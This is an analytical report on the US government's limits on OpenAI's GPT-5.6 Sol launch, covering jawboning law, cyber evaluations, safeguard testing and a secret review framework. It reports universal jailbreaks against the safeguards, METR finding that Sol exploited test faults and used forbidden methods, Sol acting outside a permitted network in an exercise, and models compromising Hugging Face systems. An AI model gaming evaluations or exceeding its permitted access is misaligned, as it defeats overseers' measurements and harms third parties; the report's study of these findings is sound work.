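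Under *Vullo*, a court asks whether a reasonable person would understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. It can consider the official's words and tone, the official's regulatory power, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences, but no single factor is decisive.

These considerations conflict in the Sol case. Lutnick claimed a power to restrict AI models and had used it twelve days before he called Altman. Nobody outside the conversations knows their exact words or tone, and no public account describes an official mentioning consequences. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, which suggests it perceived no threat, but it said so while it still needed officials to support a wider launch.

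It would be harder to show that officials wanted to suppress speech. Their stated concern was hacking, and nobody has reported that they objected to OpenAI's opinions or to what GPT-5.6 might say about politics. In Anthropic's case against the Department of War, by contrast, Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" when he announced the penalties. The judge cited *Vullo* to reject the government's claim that a contract dispute could not involve protected speech. But the speech in that case was Anthropic's argument about how the military should use AI, not the release of a model. If officials had punished OpenAI for criticising the customer approvals, it would have had a similar claim.

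Courts have not settled whether the test covers the release of a model. One argument for applying it is based on users' speech. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) about a lawsuit seeking a court order to make OpenAI cut off one user. He saw no constitutional problem if OpenAI did so by choice, but thought a court order would raise one because people use ChatGPT to create speech. Officials who press OpenAI to keep a new model from the public might raise the same problem for many more people. But the GPT-5.6 limits applied to customers regardless of what they wanted to write, and ChatGPT users still had OpenAI's older models, so a court might treat the limits as a security measure with a side effect on speech.

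Even if the First Amendment does not apply, *Bantam Books* weakens the White House's argument. The distributor was legally free to refuse, but the Court did not regard his compliance as voluntary.

### What evidence would decide the matter

Any written request from the two White House offices and notes of Lutnick's call to Altman would be the best places to start. If either mentioned export controls or another penalty, it would be hard to argue that nobody had threatened OpenAI. The administration's account would be much stronger if officials wrote that the company was free to decline and intended no penalty if it did. Sworn testimony from Altman, Lutnick and the heads of the two offices could establish what they said but did not write down.

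Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress requested some of this evidence in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether officials had first requested a voluntary pause from Anthropic and whether Commerce had sent, or intended to send, equivalent letters to other developers.

Five Democratic senators asked about informal pressure in a letter that the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published on 3 August. They asked what legal authority officials relied on when telling a company to change a model, including when officials raised "the prospect of an export control" if the company did not comply. They also asked how the administration kept records of such demands. Those records could show whether the "many changes" Altman made during the talks were OpenAI's own ideas or conditions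 for the launch.

OpenAI's internal messages from the days before the preview would help show whether its executives believed they could refuse. A draft export-control letter for GPT-5.6 would show that the Commerce Department was prepared to act, but it would help explain OpenAI's decision only if the company knew about the letter.

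## Were Sol's cyber abilities dangerous enough to justify the limits?

Officials limited the launch because they thought Sol could help people break into computer systems. They released no test results to support this, so the public evidence comes mainly from OpenAI and the outside testers it gave the model to.

### The "High" and "Critical" levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three areas of risk: cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. In each area, OpenAI grades its models against two thresholds, "High" and "Critical".

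According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

A model reaches Critical if it can do either of these things:

- find flaws and build working zero-day exploits of every severity level in many well-defended critical systems, without human help;
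- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

An exploit is an attack that takes advantage of a software flaw. It is a zero-day exploit if the software's maker does not yet know about the flaw.

To be rated Critical, a model must therefore be able to attack harder targets and work more independently. A model could be very useful to skilled human hackers and still not qualify, because both parts of the definition concern what the model can do with little or no human direction.

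OpenAI rated Sol, Terra and Luna High rather than Critical. It had already given GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 the same rating. OpenAI releases models rated High if it decides that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

### OpenAI's tests of Sol

OpenAI tested for High ability with 63 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system or decode a program to find a hidden piece of text. It chose challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved. Sol scored 96.7%, so the set is now too easy to measure how far Sol exceeds the threshold.

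ExploitBench and ExploitGym are harder. OpenAI used them to compare models rather than to decide between High and Critical.

ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript code. For each flaw, the model gets the faulty version, the fix and a short description of the bug. Graders check which of 16 steps it completes, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants. The model has five attempts at each flaw and gets credit for any step it completes in any attempt. Sol's score of 73.5% is the average share of steps completed, not the share of flaws it fully exploited. The test also leaves out the defences of a complete browser.

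ExploitGym has 869 challenges, drawn from V8, the Linux kernel and many other programs. In each challenge, the model starts with an input that triggers a flaw in the program and has to build a working attack from it. It gets no credit for partial progress. Sol succeeded in 24.9% of the challenges with two hours for each, compared with 15.1% for GPT-5.5. With six hours, Sol succeeded in 33.7%.

OpenAI showed most of its June results as charts and gave exact scores at the public launch. The figures in the table below come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). They include scores on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can find and reproduce flaws in browsers' JavaScript engines from limited information.

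| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | 96.7% | 91.8% | 85.2% | 88.1% | not given |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% | 57.7% | 48.9% | 45.8% | not given |
| ExploitBench | 73.5% | 52.9% | 33.2% | 47.9% | 74.2% |
| ExploitGym | 33.7% | 23.2% | 12.4% | 15.1% | not given |

Scores from different announcements are hard to compare. In June, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported an ExploitGym score of 25.95% for GPT-5.5, above the 15.1% OpenAI published in July. Time limits and test set-ups can evidently affect scores as much as the difference between two models.

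To decide whether Sol was Critical, OpenAI also tested it on widely used, well-defended software, including Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based. Sol had a lot of computing power and could follow many leads at once for several days. It found real bugs and some exploitation primitives, the building blocks of an attack. In one case, Sol gained some control over a flaw that GPT-5.5 had only been able to use to crash a program.

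Sol never combined these pieces into a complete working attack. OpenAI found that the model searched widely enough but was poor at judging which leads deserved more work and at turning crashes into usable exploits. The company took this as evidence that Sol was below Critical.

Success in such a trial proves that a model can do a task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with more time, better tools or help from an expert. OpenAI therefore described its evaluations as a lower bound on what its models can do.

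In August, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders. It had built the model on Sol and trained it further to find zero-day flaws, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers used it to find two unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could combine to escape Chrome's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. OpenAI still rated the model High. Ordinary customers could not have given Sol that extra training, but a skilled attacker could have guided it, and the Chromium and Firefox trials were not designed to measure the effect of human guidance.

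### The safeguards and the evidence for them

Most of these scores describe Sol with its cyber safeguards reduced. Customers got a more restricted model. OpenAI's protections worked in several layers:

- it trained the models to refuse prohibited requests;
- classifiers checked conversations for signs of misuse as they happened and could pause an answer while a reasoning model reviewed it;
- OpenAI could review an account's activity across many conversations, and restrict or ban the user;
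- only verified users could apply for help with the most sensitive security work.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, roughly 80 years of computing on a single Nvidia A100 chip, to run automated attacks on its safeguards. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without being adapted to each one. OpenAI then tried the best one on CyberGym with the safeguards running, and it succeeded on 10% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the jailbreak succeeded on none.

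Four private testing firms also attacked the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, says the company dealt with everything the firms found before the public launch.

These results show that OpenAI looked hard for weaknesses and fixed many of them, but not how many remained. The fall from 10% to zero applies to one attack, and a count of GPU-hours doesn't show how many of the possible attacks the testing covered. OpenAI acknowledged in its preview announcement that no evaluation can cover every product set-up, multi-step attack or real-world use.

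OpenAI also reported that in June its monitoring system caught 81.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a test set, compared with 94.8% of the biology cases. OpenAI had made the set deliberately difficult, so the system would probably miss a smaller share of ordinary misuse. The company also argued that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that an attacker who had to get around the safeguards each time would make slow progress. That is a good reason to worry less about isolated failures, but it does not apply to a universal jailbreak, which could work throughout an attack.

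The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found this kind of weakness when it tested the safeguards over several rounds, with OpenAI making repairs after each. In every round up to the launch, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some allowed long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to fix the specific problems the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

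UK AISI's testers had inside information and live feedback that criminals would not have, so criminals would probably have needed longer. Their result is still the best published evidence for caution about Sol. It concerns the safeguards that OpenAI's case for releasing a High model depended on.

### Outside tests of the model itself

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, tried Sol on current software and devices with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol succeeded in 19 of 197 challenges. The system card gives results for GPT-5.5 that add up to 11 of 205, although the two sets of challenges differed slightly. Sol's success rate was nearly twice that of GPT-5.5, but both models failed more than 90% of the time and neither solved any of the hardest challenges.

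Sol found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and in several current phone models. In another trial, it detected that a program's developers had just fixed a bug in their source code. It built a working attack on the unfixed version within five hours of the fix, while users had to wait four days for the next release. A capable attacker could exploit such a delay even if the model helped defenders more than attackers overall.

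Irregular still considered Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, which had also found the most severe flaws. Each success cost about as much as with the older model, or slightly more. Sol remained weak against well-defended targets and at running a complete operation. Irregular tested Sol without the safeguards that customers would face, so the results show the model's ability but not the risk from the product on sale.

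UK AISI found a larger improvement. In a simulated attack on a company network, Sol completed all 32 steps in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Sol never finished a second simulation that had more protections. The institute judged that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks if it already had access to them and was told to attack. It cautioned that real networks are larger and more complicated than its simulations.

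METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measured something broader. It gave Sol a set of software tasks and estimated its "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR treated shortcuts, because Sol often exploited faults in the test or used methods that the rules forbade. METR (2026) gave three figures:

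- about 11 hours if it counted those attempts as failures, its normal method;
- more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes;
- 71 hours if it left them out, with a plausible range from 13 hours to 11,400.

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that 11 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. The tasks tested programming, not hacking, so even a reliable figure would be weak evidence of whether Sol could hack a bank. METR concluded, partly from other scores OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research work.

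The shortcuts are a concern in themselves. METR detected them in Sol at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In late July, UK AISI ran a cyber exercise with the classifiers switched off and found that some models had acted outside the permitted network. OpenAI (2026) reported that Sol was responsible for 2 of the 19 incidents and another company's models for the rest. An agent that breaks rules can do damage even when its user means no harm, but officials asked for the June limits because of hacking.

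METR wrote its report under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to rely on its evaluation as formal oversight. The UK AISI results above come from OpenAI's summaries. OpenAI therefore had a say in much of what the public learned about its model, though this is no reason to think the results are false, especially since some of them are embarrassing to the company.

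### What the government has not published

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during the preview but does not appear to have published any results. OpenAI reported no CAISI findings in the cybersecurity or safeguards sections of either system card, though it did report UK AISI's.

CAISI does publish some of its work. On 8 July, the day before Sol's public launch, it completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI may have had good reasons to treat GPT-5.6 differently, since it was working with an American company's confidential information, and details of a weakness could help attackers. But a summary as general as UK AISI's would have revealed little that attackers could use.

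The public also does not know whether the NSA or other agencies tested Sol, what they found, or whether Sol would have crossed the classified threshold for a covered frontier model. Officials have not identified any result that led them to ask for the limits or to support lifting them. They may have had secret evidence of a danger that the published tests missed, or little more than OpenAI's own figures.

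### Whether Sol added to the existing risk

Limiting Sol would have protected very few people if criminals could already get the same help elsewhere, and GPT-5.5 was the obvious alternative. At the end of April, Willison (2026) pointed out that UK AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos in cyber ability and that, unlike Mythos, it was already generally available. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* described the same finding. If being "Mythos-like" was reason enough to hold a model back, officials should have been just as worried about GPT-5.5.

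On ExploitBench, however, GPT-5.5 scored 47.9%, well below Mythos Preview's 74.2%, while Sol nearly matched Mythos Preview. Sol had caught up in turning flaws into attacks, the ability most likely to worry people who defend banks or power grids. Sol's better results in UK AISI's network simulation also suggest that it gave attackers capabilities that GPT-5.5 did not.

Anthropic's Fable 5 became another alternative to Sol when it returned on 1 July. Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model, scored 78% on ExploitBench, so the public could already use a product whose underlying model was at least as strong as Sol on that test. Any extra risk from Sol depended more on whether its safeguards were weaker than Fable's. No published test has compared the two models' safeguards.

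Downloadable models were further behind. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The newer Opus 4.8 scored only 40% on ExploitBench, so GLM-5.2 was probably well short of Sol. But people can use GLM-5.2 without having to get past a company's live monitoring, and they can keep using it even if the developer withdraws it. Restricting Sol therefore does less to prevent attacks that GLM-5.2 can already handle.

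Sol therefore probably added some risk, mainly by making exploits easier to build. Its improvement over GPT-5.5 was modest in Irregular's tests on actual systems and larger in the benchmarks and simulations.

### How much weight the rating can bear

OpenAI's rating seems to support its objection. Sol fell below the company's threshold for extreme danger, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 with the same High rating. Outside testers also found Sol weak against hard targets. OpenAI argued that wide access would help defenders more than attackers because Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks.

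But OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, chose the tests, ran most of them and decided what the results meant, all while preparing to sell the model. Even if it did this honestly, the government had no obligation to adopt the same threshold. Critical mostly concerns attacks on well-defended targets, and many hospitals, schools and small businesses are poorly defended. UK AISI's finding about small networks is more relevant to these organisations than Sol's failure to break into Firefox.

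The rating also depends on testing a model largely by itself, a limitation OpenAI had acknowledged. Criminals can use several models, add their own software and take over when the AI gets stuck. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards, including Sol, had compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) later attributed the compromise mainly to an internal research model.

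This is weak evidence about the danger of releasing Sol, because Sol played only a lesser part and lacked its normal safeguards. It also came too late to influence the June decision. But it makes the earlier trials less reassuring about what such models can do together. OpenAI kept the August version of Sol at High but warned that its upcoming Astra models might be Critical.

On the public evidence, a short staged release of Sol was a reasonable precaution. UK AISI's success in getting past the safeguards is a stronger reason for it than Sol's raw ability. But the institute still expected to find more jailbreaks when Sol went on general sale. If that risk justified limits on 26 June, the administration needed to explain why it no longer did on 9 July.

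The case for restricting Luna was much weaker than the case for restricting Sol. Luna scored below GPT-5.5 on three of the four tests in the table and only slightly above it on the other. Luna cost a fifth as much, so an attacker could have run more copies for the same money, but no published test shows that this would make up for its weaker abilities. Terra beat GPT-5.5 on all four tests at half the price, so the case for restricting it falls between those for Luna and Sol.

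The tests also do not explain why officials had to approve the customers. OpenAI had planned its own staged launch and was already checking the identities of security researchers who wanted fewer restrictions. People outside the process do not know which foreign organisations officials removed from OpenAI's list, or why, so they cannot judge whether giving those organisations Sol would have been dangerous.

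## What did the thirteen days of limits cost and achieve?

OpenAI complained that the June process kept its best tools from people who needed them. Nearly all its customers did go without Sol for thirteen days, from 26 June to 9 July. But OpenAI had its own reasons for releasing Sol in stages, so the government's request was responsible only for the delay and exclusion it added to OpenAI's plan.

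### How many customers had to wait

About 20 organisations had access when the preview opened. By comparison, nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on GPT-5.5 before its public release in April, according to NeuronFeed, an AI news site. If OpenAI wanted a group of similar size for GPT-5.6, the limits initially excluded about nine in ten of them.

OpenAI expected to add more companies in the second week, but neither it nor the government published how many joined or when. Engadget reported that OpenAI opened the preview "globally" late on 7 July, the only expansion with a known date. Customers admitted then had waited eleven days instead of thirteen. On 9 July, Quartz still put the number of preview partners at roughly 20.

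At least one tester lost access to the model. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot company T3 Chat, wrote that he "quickly started to go insane" without GPT-5.6, according to Axios. He did not explain when or why he lost access. If the government's limits were the reason, they took the model away from an existing tester as well as delaying new customers.

### How much of the delay OpenAI had planned

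OpenAI cited both the limits of testing and Sol's big step up in ability as reasons for a phased release, and it planned two more weeks of human testing before launch. Two weeks from 26 June is 10 July, the day after the public got the models. On that schedule, the government's request did not delay the public release.

That is the lowest plausible estimate. OpenAI may have allowed two weeks for testing because it already knew that officials would delay the launch. Otherwise, it might have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June and kept testing afterwards, in which case the request delayed the full release by all thirteen days. OpenAI has not published the plan it showed officials before Lutnick's call, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the thirteen days, if any, were due to the request.

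The effect on the size of the preview is clearer. OpenAI had not expected a limit of about 20 customers, so its own preview would probably have been larger. The harm that can most confidently be attributed to the government fell on the organisations that the smaller preview left out.

### Costs to customers and defenders

Most of the harm OpenAI described is a prediction, but the effect on prices is easy to calculate. A company that bought 100 million output tokens from GPT-5.5 during the preview paid $3,000, and would have paid $1,500 for the same number from the similarly capable Terra.

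Customers who write software with AI agents missed a further saving. Altman told CNBC that Sol was 54% more token-efficient at that work, Quartz reported.

OpenAI has not published an estimate of lost revenue. Customers who stayed with GPT-5.5 kept paying, and some paid more than they would have for Terra. OpenAI would have lost sales from people who were waiting for Sol before subscribing or spending more, but many of them could have bought it two weeks later.

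Cyber defenders are the most important group in OpenAI's complaint. OpenAI argued in its preview system card that defenders' opportunity to fix flaws before attackers exploit them "may narrow as offensive capabilities improve". If so, even a short delay could matter. A security team with early access could have searched its own products for flaws like those Irregular found with Sol.

No public account, however, identifies a break-in that Sol would have prevented, or a flaw that stayed open because a defender could not use Sol. Many defenders also had good substitutes. Vetted security teams had the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, and the organisations on Lutnick's list had Anthropic's Mythos 5. Defenders abroad had fewer options, because Lutnick's list was entirely American and officials had removed a handful of foreign organisations from OpenAI's list. They probably had the best grounds for complaint,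 though it is not known whether any of the removed organisations did security work.

The limits also kept Sol from attackers for the same thirteen days. Defenders gain from such a delay if they get the model first and use the time to repair their systems. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a newsletter article, noted that OpenAI disclosed little about the approved organisations. If few of them were security teams, the delay gave defenders hardly any head start.

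### Business lost to competitors

OpenAI faced little competition from Anthropic during the first five days because Fable 5 was offline. That left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the best model available, according to The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, so for the remaining eight days the public could buy it but not Sol.

Sol would have been a serious competitor to Fable 5. In its launch post, which Tabbit reproduced, OpenAI reported that Sol came within one point of Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad measure of AI ability, and finished the tasks 61% faster at roughly half the estimated cost. Customers who chose Fable in those eight days did not have this cheaper option.

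It is unclear how many would have picked Sol. The early users Axios quoted were divided. The investor Matt Shumer thought Fable was "quite a bit better" on almost every task he tried, while others found GPT-5.6 more reliable for ordinary work. Neither company has published figures showing that customers moved to Anthropic because of the delay. Meta and SpaceXAI also released updated models in the week of Sol's public launch, so OpenAI faced more new competition than it would have in late June.

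A loss to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is even harder to show. GLM-5.2 probably had much less cyber ability than Sol, and OpenAI's customers still had GPT-5.5. The limits might have led a foreign company to prefer a model that Washington could not withdraw, but the shutdown of Fable would have given it a stronger reason, since Anthropic's customers lost a product they were already using.

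### What changed before the public launch

Neither Altman nor CAISI has described the results of the talks and tests during the preview, so the best available evidence comes from comparing OpenAI's two system cards.

| | Preview card, 26 June | Final card, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's judgement of the safeguards | Sufficient for the preview period | Sufficient for general release |
| Success of the best automated jailbreak after repairs | 0% | 0% |
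| Cybersecurity test cases the monitor caught | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Biology test cases the monitor caught | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Safeguard testing by private firms | Mentioned in general terms | Four firms; OpenAI addressed all their findings |
| Safeguard testing by UK AISI | Not reported | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |
| Harmful activity blocked, compared with earlier models | Not given | Roughly ten times more |

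OpenAI had already repaired the weakness behind its best automated jailbreak by 26 June, so the preview did not produce that improvement. The monitor's overall cybersecurity score fell by one percentage point. Its score for spotting dangerous requests rose from 71.6% to 74.9%, while its score for spotting dangerous answers fell from 81.0% to 79.8%. OpenAI did not give the size of the test set or explain the changes, so these small differences may not be meaningful.

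OpenAI measured the tenfold increase in blocking against its previous models, not against the version that preview customers used, so the stricter blocking may have been in place from the first day. OpenAI described it as a deliberately cautious start and acknowledged that it would interrupt harmless work. Users could retry blocked requests on a less capable model. OpenAI had wanted the preview to help it reduce such interruptions, but the final card gives no figure for how often the safeguards block legitimate security work.

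Human testing produced the clearest benefit. The four private firms kept attacking the safeguards well into the preview. UK AISI kept finding jailbreaks that seemed to leave the model's hacking abilities intact, and OpenAI worked to fix each one the institute reported. Meanwhile, only a small group of approved customers could have exploited the weaknesses. OpenAI used the same safeguards for an update to GPT-5.6 in August, so the fixes probably had some lasting value.

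Whether the government deserves credit for this benefit depends on what OpenAI would have done otherwise. If OpenAI would have waited two weeks anyway to finish its own testing, the request didn't delay the public launch or give testers more time. If it would have launched on 26 June, the request delayed public access by thirteen days and allowed OpenAI to make repairs before general release. Anyone who blames the government for the whole delay should also credit it for the extra testing time.

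No published source links any change to CAISI's tests, and the final system card does not mention CAISI. The most likely candidate for such a change is a new passage about OpenAI's Trusted Access programme for security work. In July, OpenAI wrote that it was doing more to limit access for "high-risk entities" and in "high-risk jurisdictions", a statement that is not in the June card. This fits officials' concern about foreign misuse and their removal of foreign organisations from the customer list. But OpenAI did not connect the measure with the government and may already have planned it.

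If CAISI found a serious weakness and kept it secret, the limits may have achieved much more than the public record suggests.

### Whether the customer list favoured large companies

An unpublished list with about 20 places could easily favour large companies. OpenAI had a commercial reason to offer the first places to its biggest customers, and officials could probably check a well-known corporation faster than a start-up. A preview with 200 places would have left more room for small firms.

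The evidence from the few known names is inconclusive. *GPT 5.6 release*, a post by the blogger ndurner, listed Ethan Mollick, a business professor, and Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, among those with preview access, so the preview was apparently not confined to corporate staff. It is unclear whether they were on the government's first list, joined later or got access through an organisation. Browne's small company lost access, but Pietro Schirano, chief executive of the start-up MagicPath AI, wrote that he had been testing the model "for months".

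Any advantage from this one preview was probably small. A company on the list could have had a product built on Sol ready on 9 July, when its competitors were just starting. If the same companies got early access to every new model, they would have that lead each time.

### What a delay for every model would cost

OpenAI replaces its models quickly. In *GPT-5.6 Release Preview*, DrMBL counted GPT-5.6 as the sixth major release of the GPT-5 series in ten months. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is dated 23 April. The GPT-5.6 preview opened 64 days after that date and the public launch came 77 days after it, so the thirteen days of limits lengthened the public's wait for a new model by about a fifth.

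Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 60 or 90 days, and the government delays each release by 13 or 30 days. If work on the next model continues during the delay, the developer finishes as many models as before, but the public gets each one late. The fraction of the time that the public lacks the newest finished model equals the delay divided by the interval between models.

A hold could also delay the next model, for example because engineers are busy answering officials' questions or the developer needs feedback from the public. The interval between models would then grow by the length of the hold.

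| Interval between models | Hold | Share of time the newest model is unavailable | Days per year | Models per year if each hold delays the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 13 days | 22% | 79 | 5.0, down from 6.1 |
| 60 days | 30 days | 50% | 183 | 4.1, down from 6.1 |
| 90 days | 13 days | 14% | 53 | 3.5, down from 4.1 |
| 90 days | 30 days | 33% | 122 | 3.0, down from 4.1 |

These figures treat the whole hold as extra time, but much of the delay would disappear if the government tested the model while the developer ran its own final tests. If the developer's tests took 14 days anyway, a 13-day hold would add nothing and a 30-day hold would add only 16 days. Those 16 days of government delay would make the newest model unavailable for 27% of a 60-day interval, or 18% of a 90-day one. Altman also expected the next review to be "much smoother", according to Smillie, so June's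 delay may not be typical.

Under Executive Order 14409, the open-ended partner stage that follows the government's 30 days could make the public wait well beyond a month.

The harm to a developer's competitive position would depend on who else had to wait. If every developer faced the same hold, customers would get new models later but no company would fall behind the others. However, a 30-day hold could erase a developer's one-month lead over a competitor outside the scheme.

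## Did OpenAI get the repeatable process it asked for?

OpenAI accepted the June limits as a short-term step towards a repeatable process for future releases. In July, Lehane asked for that process to have set standards, timelines and procedures. Critics of informal licensing had also complained that officials could favour some developers and that nobody could appeal. Together, these requests and complaints give four tests of what followed: published criteria, fixed time limits, equal treatment of developers and a way to contest a decision.

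The administration finished a written framework on time, and OpenAI's next major model went through a government review. But officials have kept the framework private, so outsiders cannot check most of what it requires.

### The framework of 1 August

Executive Order 14409 gave three departments until 1 August to design a voluntary review of frontier models. On 3 August, a White House official said they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, officials went over it with companies in staff-level meetings. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cited three sources who said the administration did not plan to publish it.

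OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline, but they may have seen only an early version. People familiar with the plans told Semafor that these companies and Meta still had not seen the details just before the briefing.

Accounts of the attendance differ. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cited a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Officials held more than one meeting that day, which may explain the difference. Nolan wrote that the companies present agreed to the arrangement.

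The public knows the contents only from the executive order and from unnamed people familiar with the briefing.

| Part of the framework | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber benchmark and threshold | The NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold | Both are classified |
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks | Definitions of "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" |
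| Length of review | Up to 30 days | What starts the clock, and what happens if officials need longer |
| Reviewers | Officials from several agencies | Which agencies, and who settles disagreements |
| Handling of the model | A high-security environment, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | The full rules |
| Trusted partners | Developers and officials choose them together | Names, criteria and whether foreign governments qualify |

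Only the first row is secret by law, because the order classifies the benchmark and threshold. The order does not classify the framework or require officials to publish it. The missing definitions are a separate problem, because even the companies at the briefing may not have them. The framework uses the two terms without defining them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

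The limits on employees' access are also ambiguous. Nolan took them to mean that a developer's staff could not freely use a model while the government reviewed it. That would be a significant new restriction, since developers often use unreleased models internally. But the order called for safeguards against insider threats when the government holds a company's model, so the rule may instead apply to government employees.

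There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Publishing the threshold would show foreign governments what the NSA considers dangerous, and a developer could tune its model to score just below it. Neither reason applies to deadlines, appeals or the name of the office a developer should contact. The White House official gave Axios no security reason for withholding these, saying only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

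Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked the administration to publish the framework. The signatories argued that Congress needed to see it while deciding which rules to put into law.

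### How a model would go through the review

Suppose a start-up finishes a closed model with strong hacking abilities on 1 March. From what is known, releasing it to the public would take seven steps.

1. The start-up decides whether to take part. If officials never briefed it, it has to decide without reading the rules. Outsiders cannot check which models the rules cover.
2. It asks the government whether its model is a covered frontier model. Officials run the classified benchmark, and the NSA's director decides. Outsiders cannot check the score or the threshold, or whether a competitor with a similar model got a different answer.
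3. It hands over the model, which officials reportedly want as close to launch-ready as possible. They may keep access for up to 30 days, until 31 March. Outsiders cannot check when the clock started or whether a revised version would restart it.
4. Officials test the model. Outsiders cannot check who tests it, what they look for or what they find.
5. The start-up and the government choose the trusted partners. Outsiders cannot check who they are or why officials accepted them.
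6. The partners use the model. If this takes two weeks, it ends on 14 April, but the order sets no limit. Outsiders cannot check what has to happen before the stage ends.
7. The start-up launches the model. Outsiders can see the launch, but they cannot check whether officials asked for changes or a delay.

The date in step 6 depends on when the 30-day window falls. The order puts it before the partner stage, but news reports on the framework put it before "release", which could mean the public launch. If the framework moved the window, officials and partners could use the model at the same time, and the start-up might launch two weeks earlier.

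The start-up would know more than the public, because it would know its own dates and partners, and officials could share their assessment with it. But it would not know how officials had treated anyone else, so it could not tell whether it had a reason to complain.

### Complaints from smaller developers

Smaller developers worry first about being left out of the conversation. Semafor noted that companies without a briefing would face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. A large laboratory can send its chief executive to meet cabinet members. Semafor reported in *OpenAI’s Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline* that Altman was due to see Bessent and Lutnick in the last days before the deadline, as part of an effort to brief policymakers on OpenAI's latest model.

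Nolan's sources said the framework appears to leave out open-weight models, and companies that make them were unsure whether they could submit one. Being left out would spare these companies a review and could help them catch up with the leaders, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

The exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds. A developer cannot recall open weights after release, so reviewing them beforehand is more useful than reviewing closed models. Nolan pointed out that the exclusion covers the Chinese models that most worry Washington, although a voluntary American review would probably not have reached Alibaba or DeepSeek.

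Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the scheme a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than Biden's policy. The vetting does happen behind closed doors, but whether it amounts to licensing depends on what officials do when a developer declines to take part or launches against their advice. There is no public example of either under the framework. Trahan objected to the choice of agencies, arguing that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

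The complaints about competition are still predictions. None of the developers and critics Nolan described pointed to a company that had lost customers because of the framework, which was days old at the time.

### GPT-6 Astra

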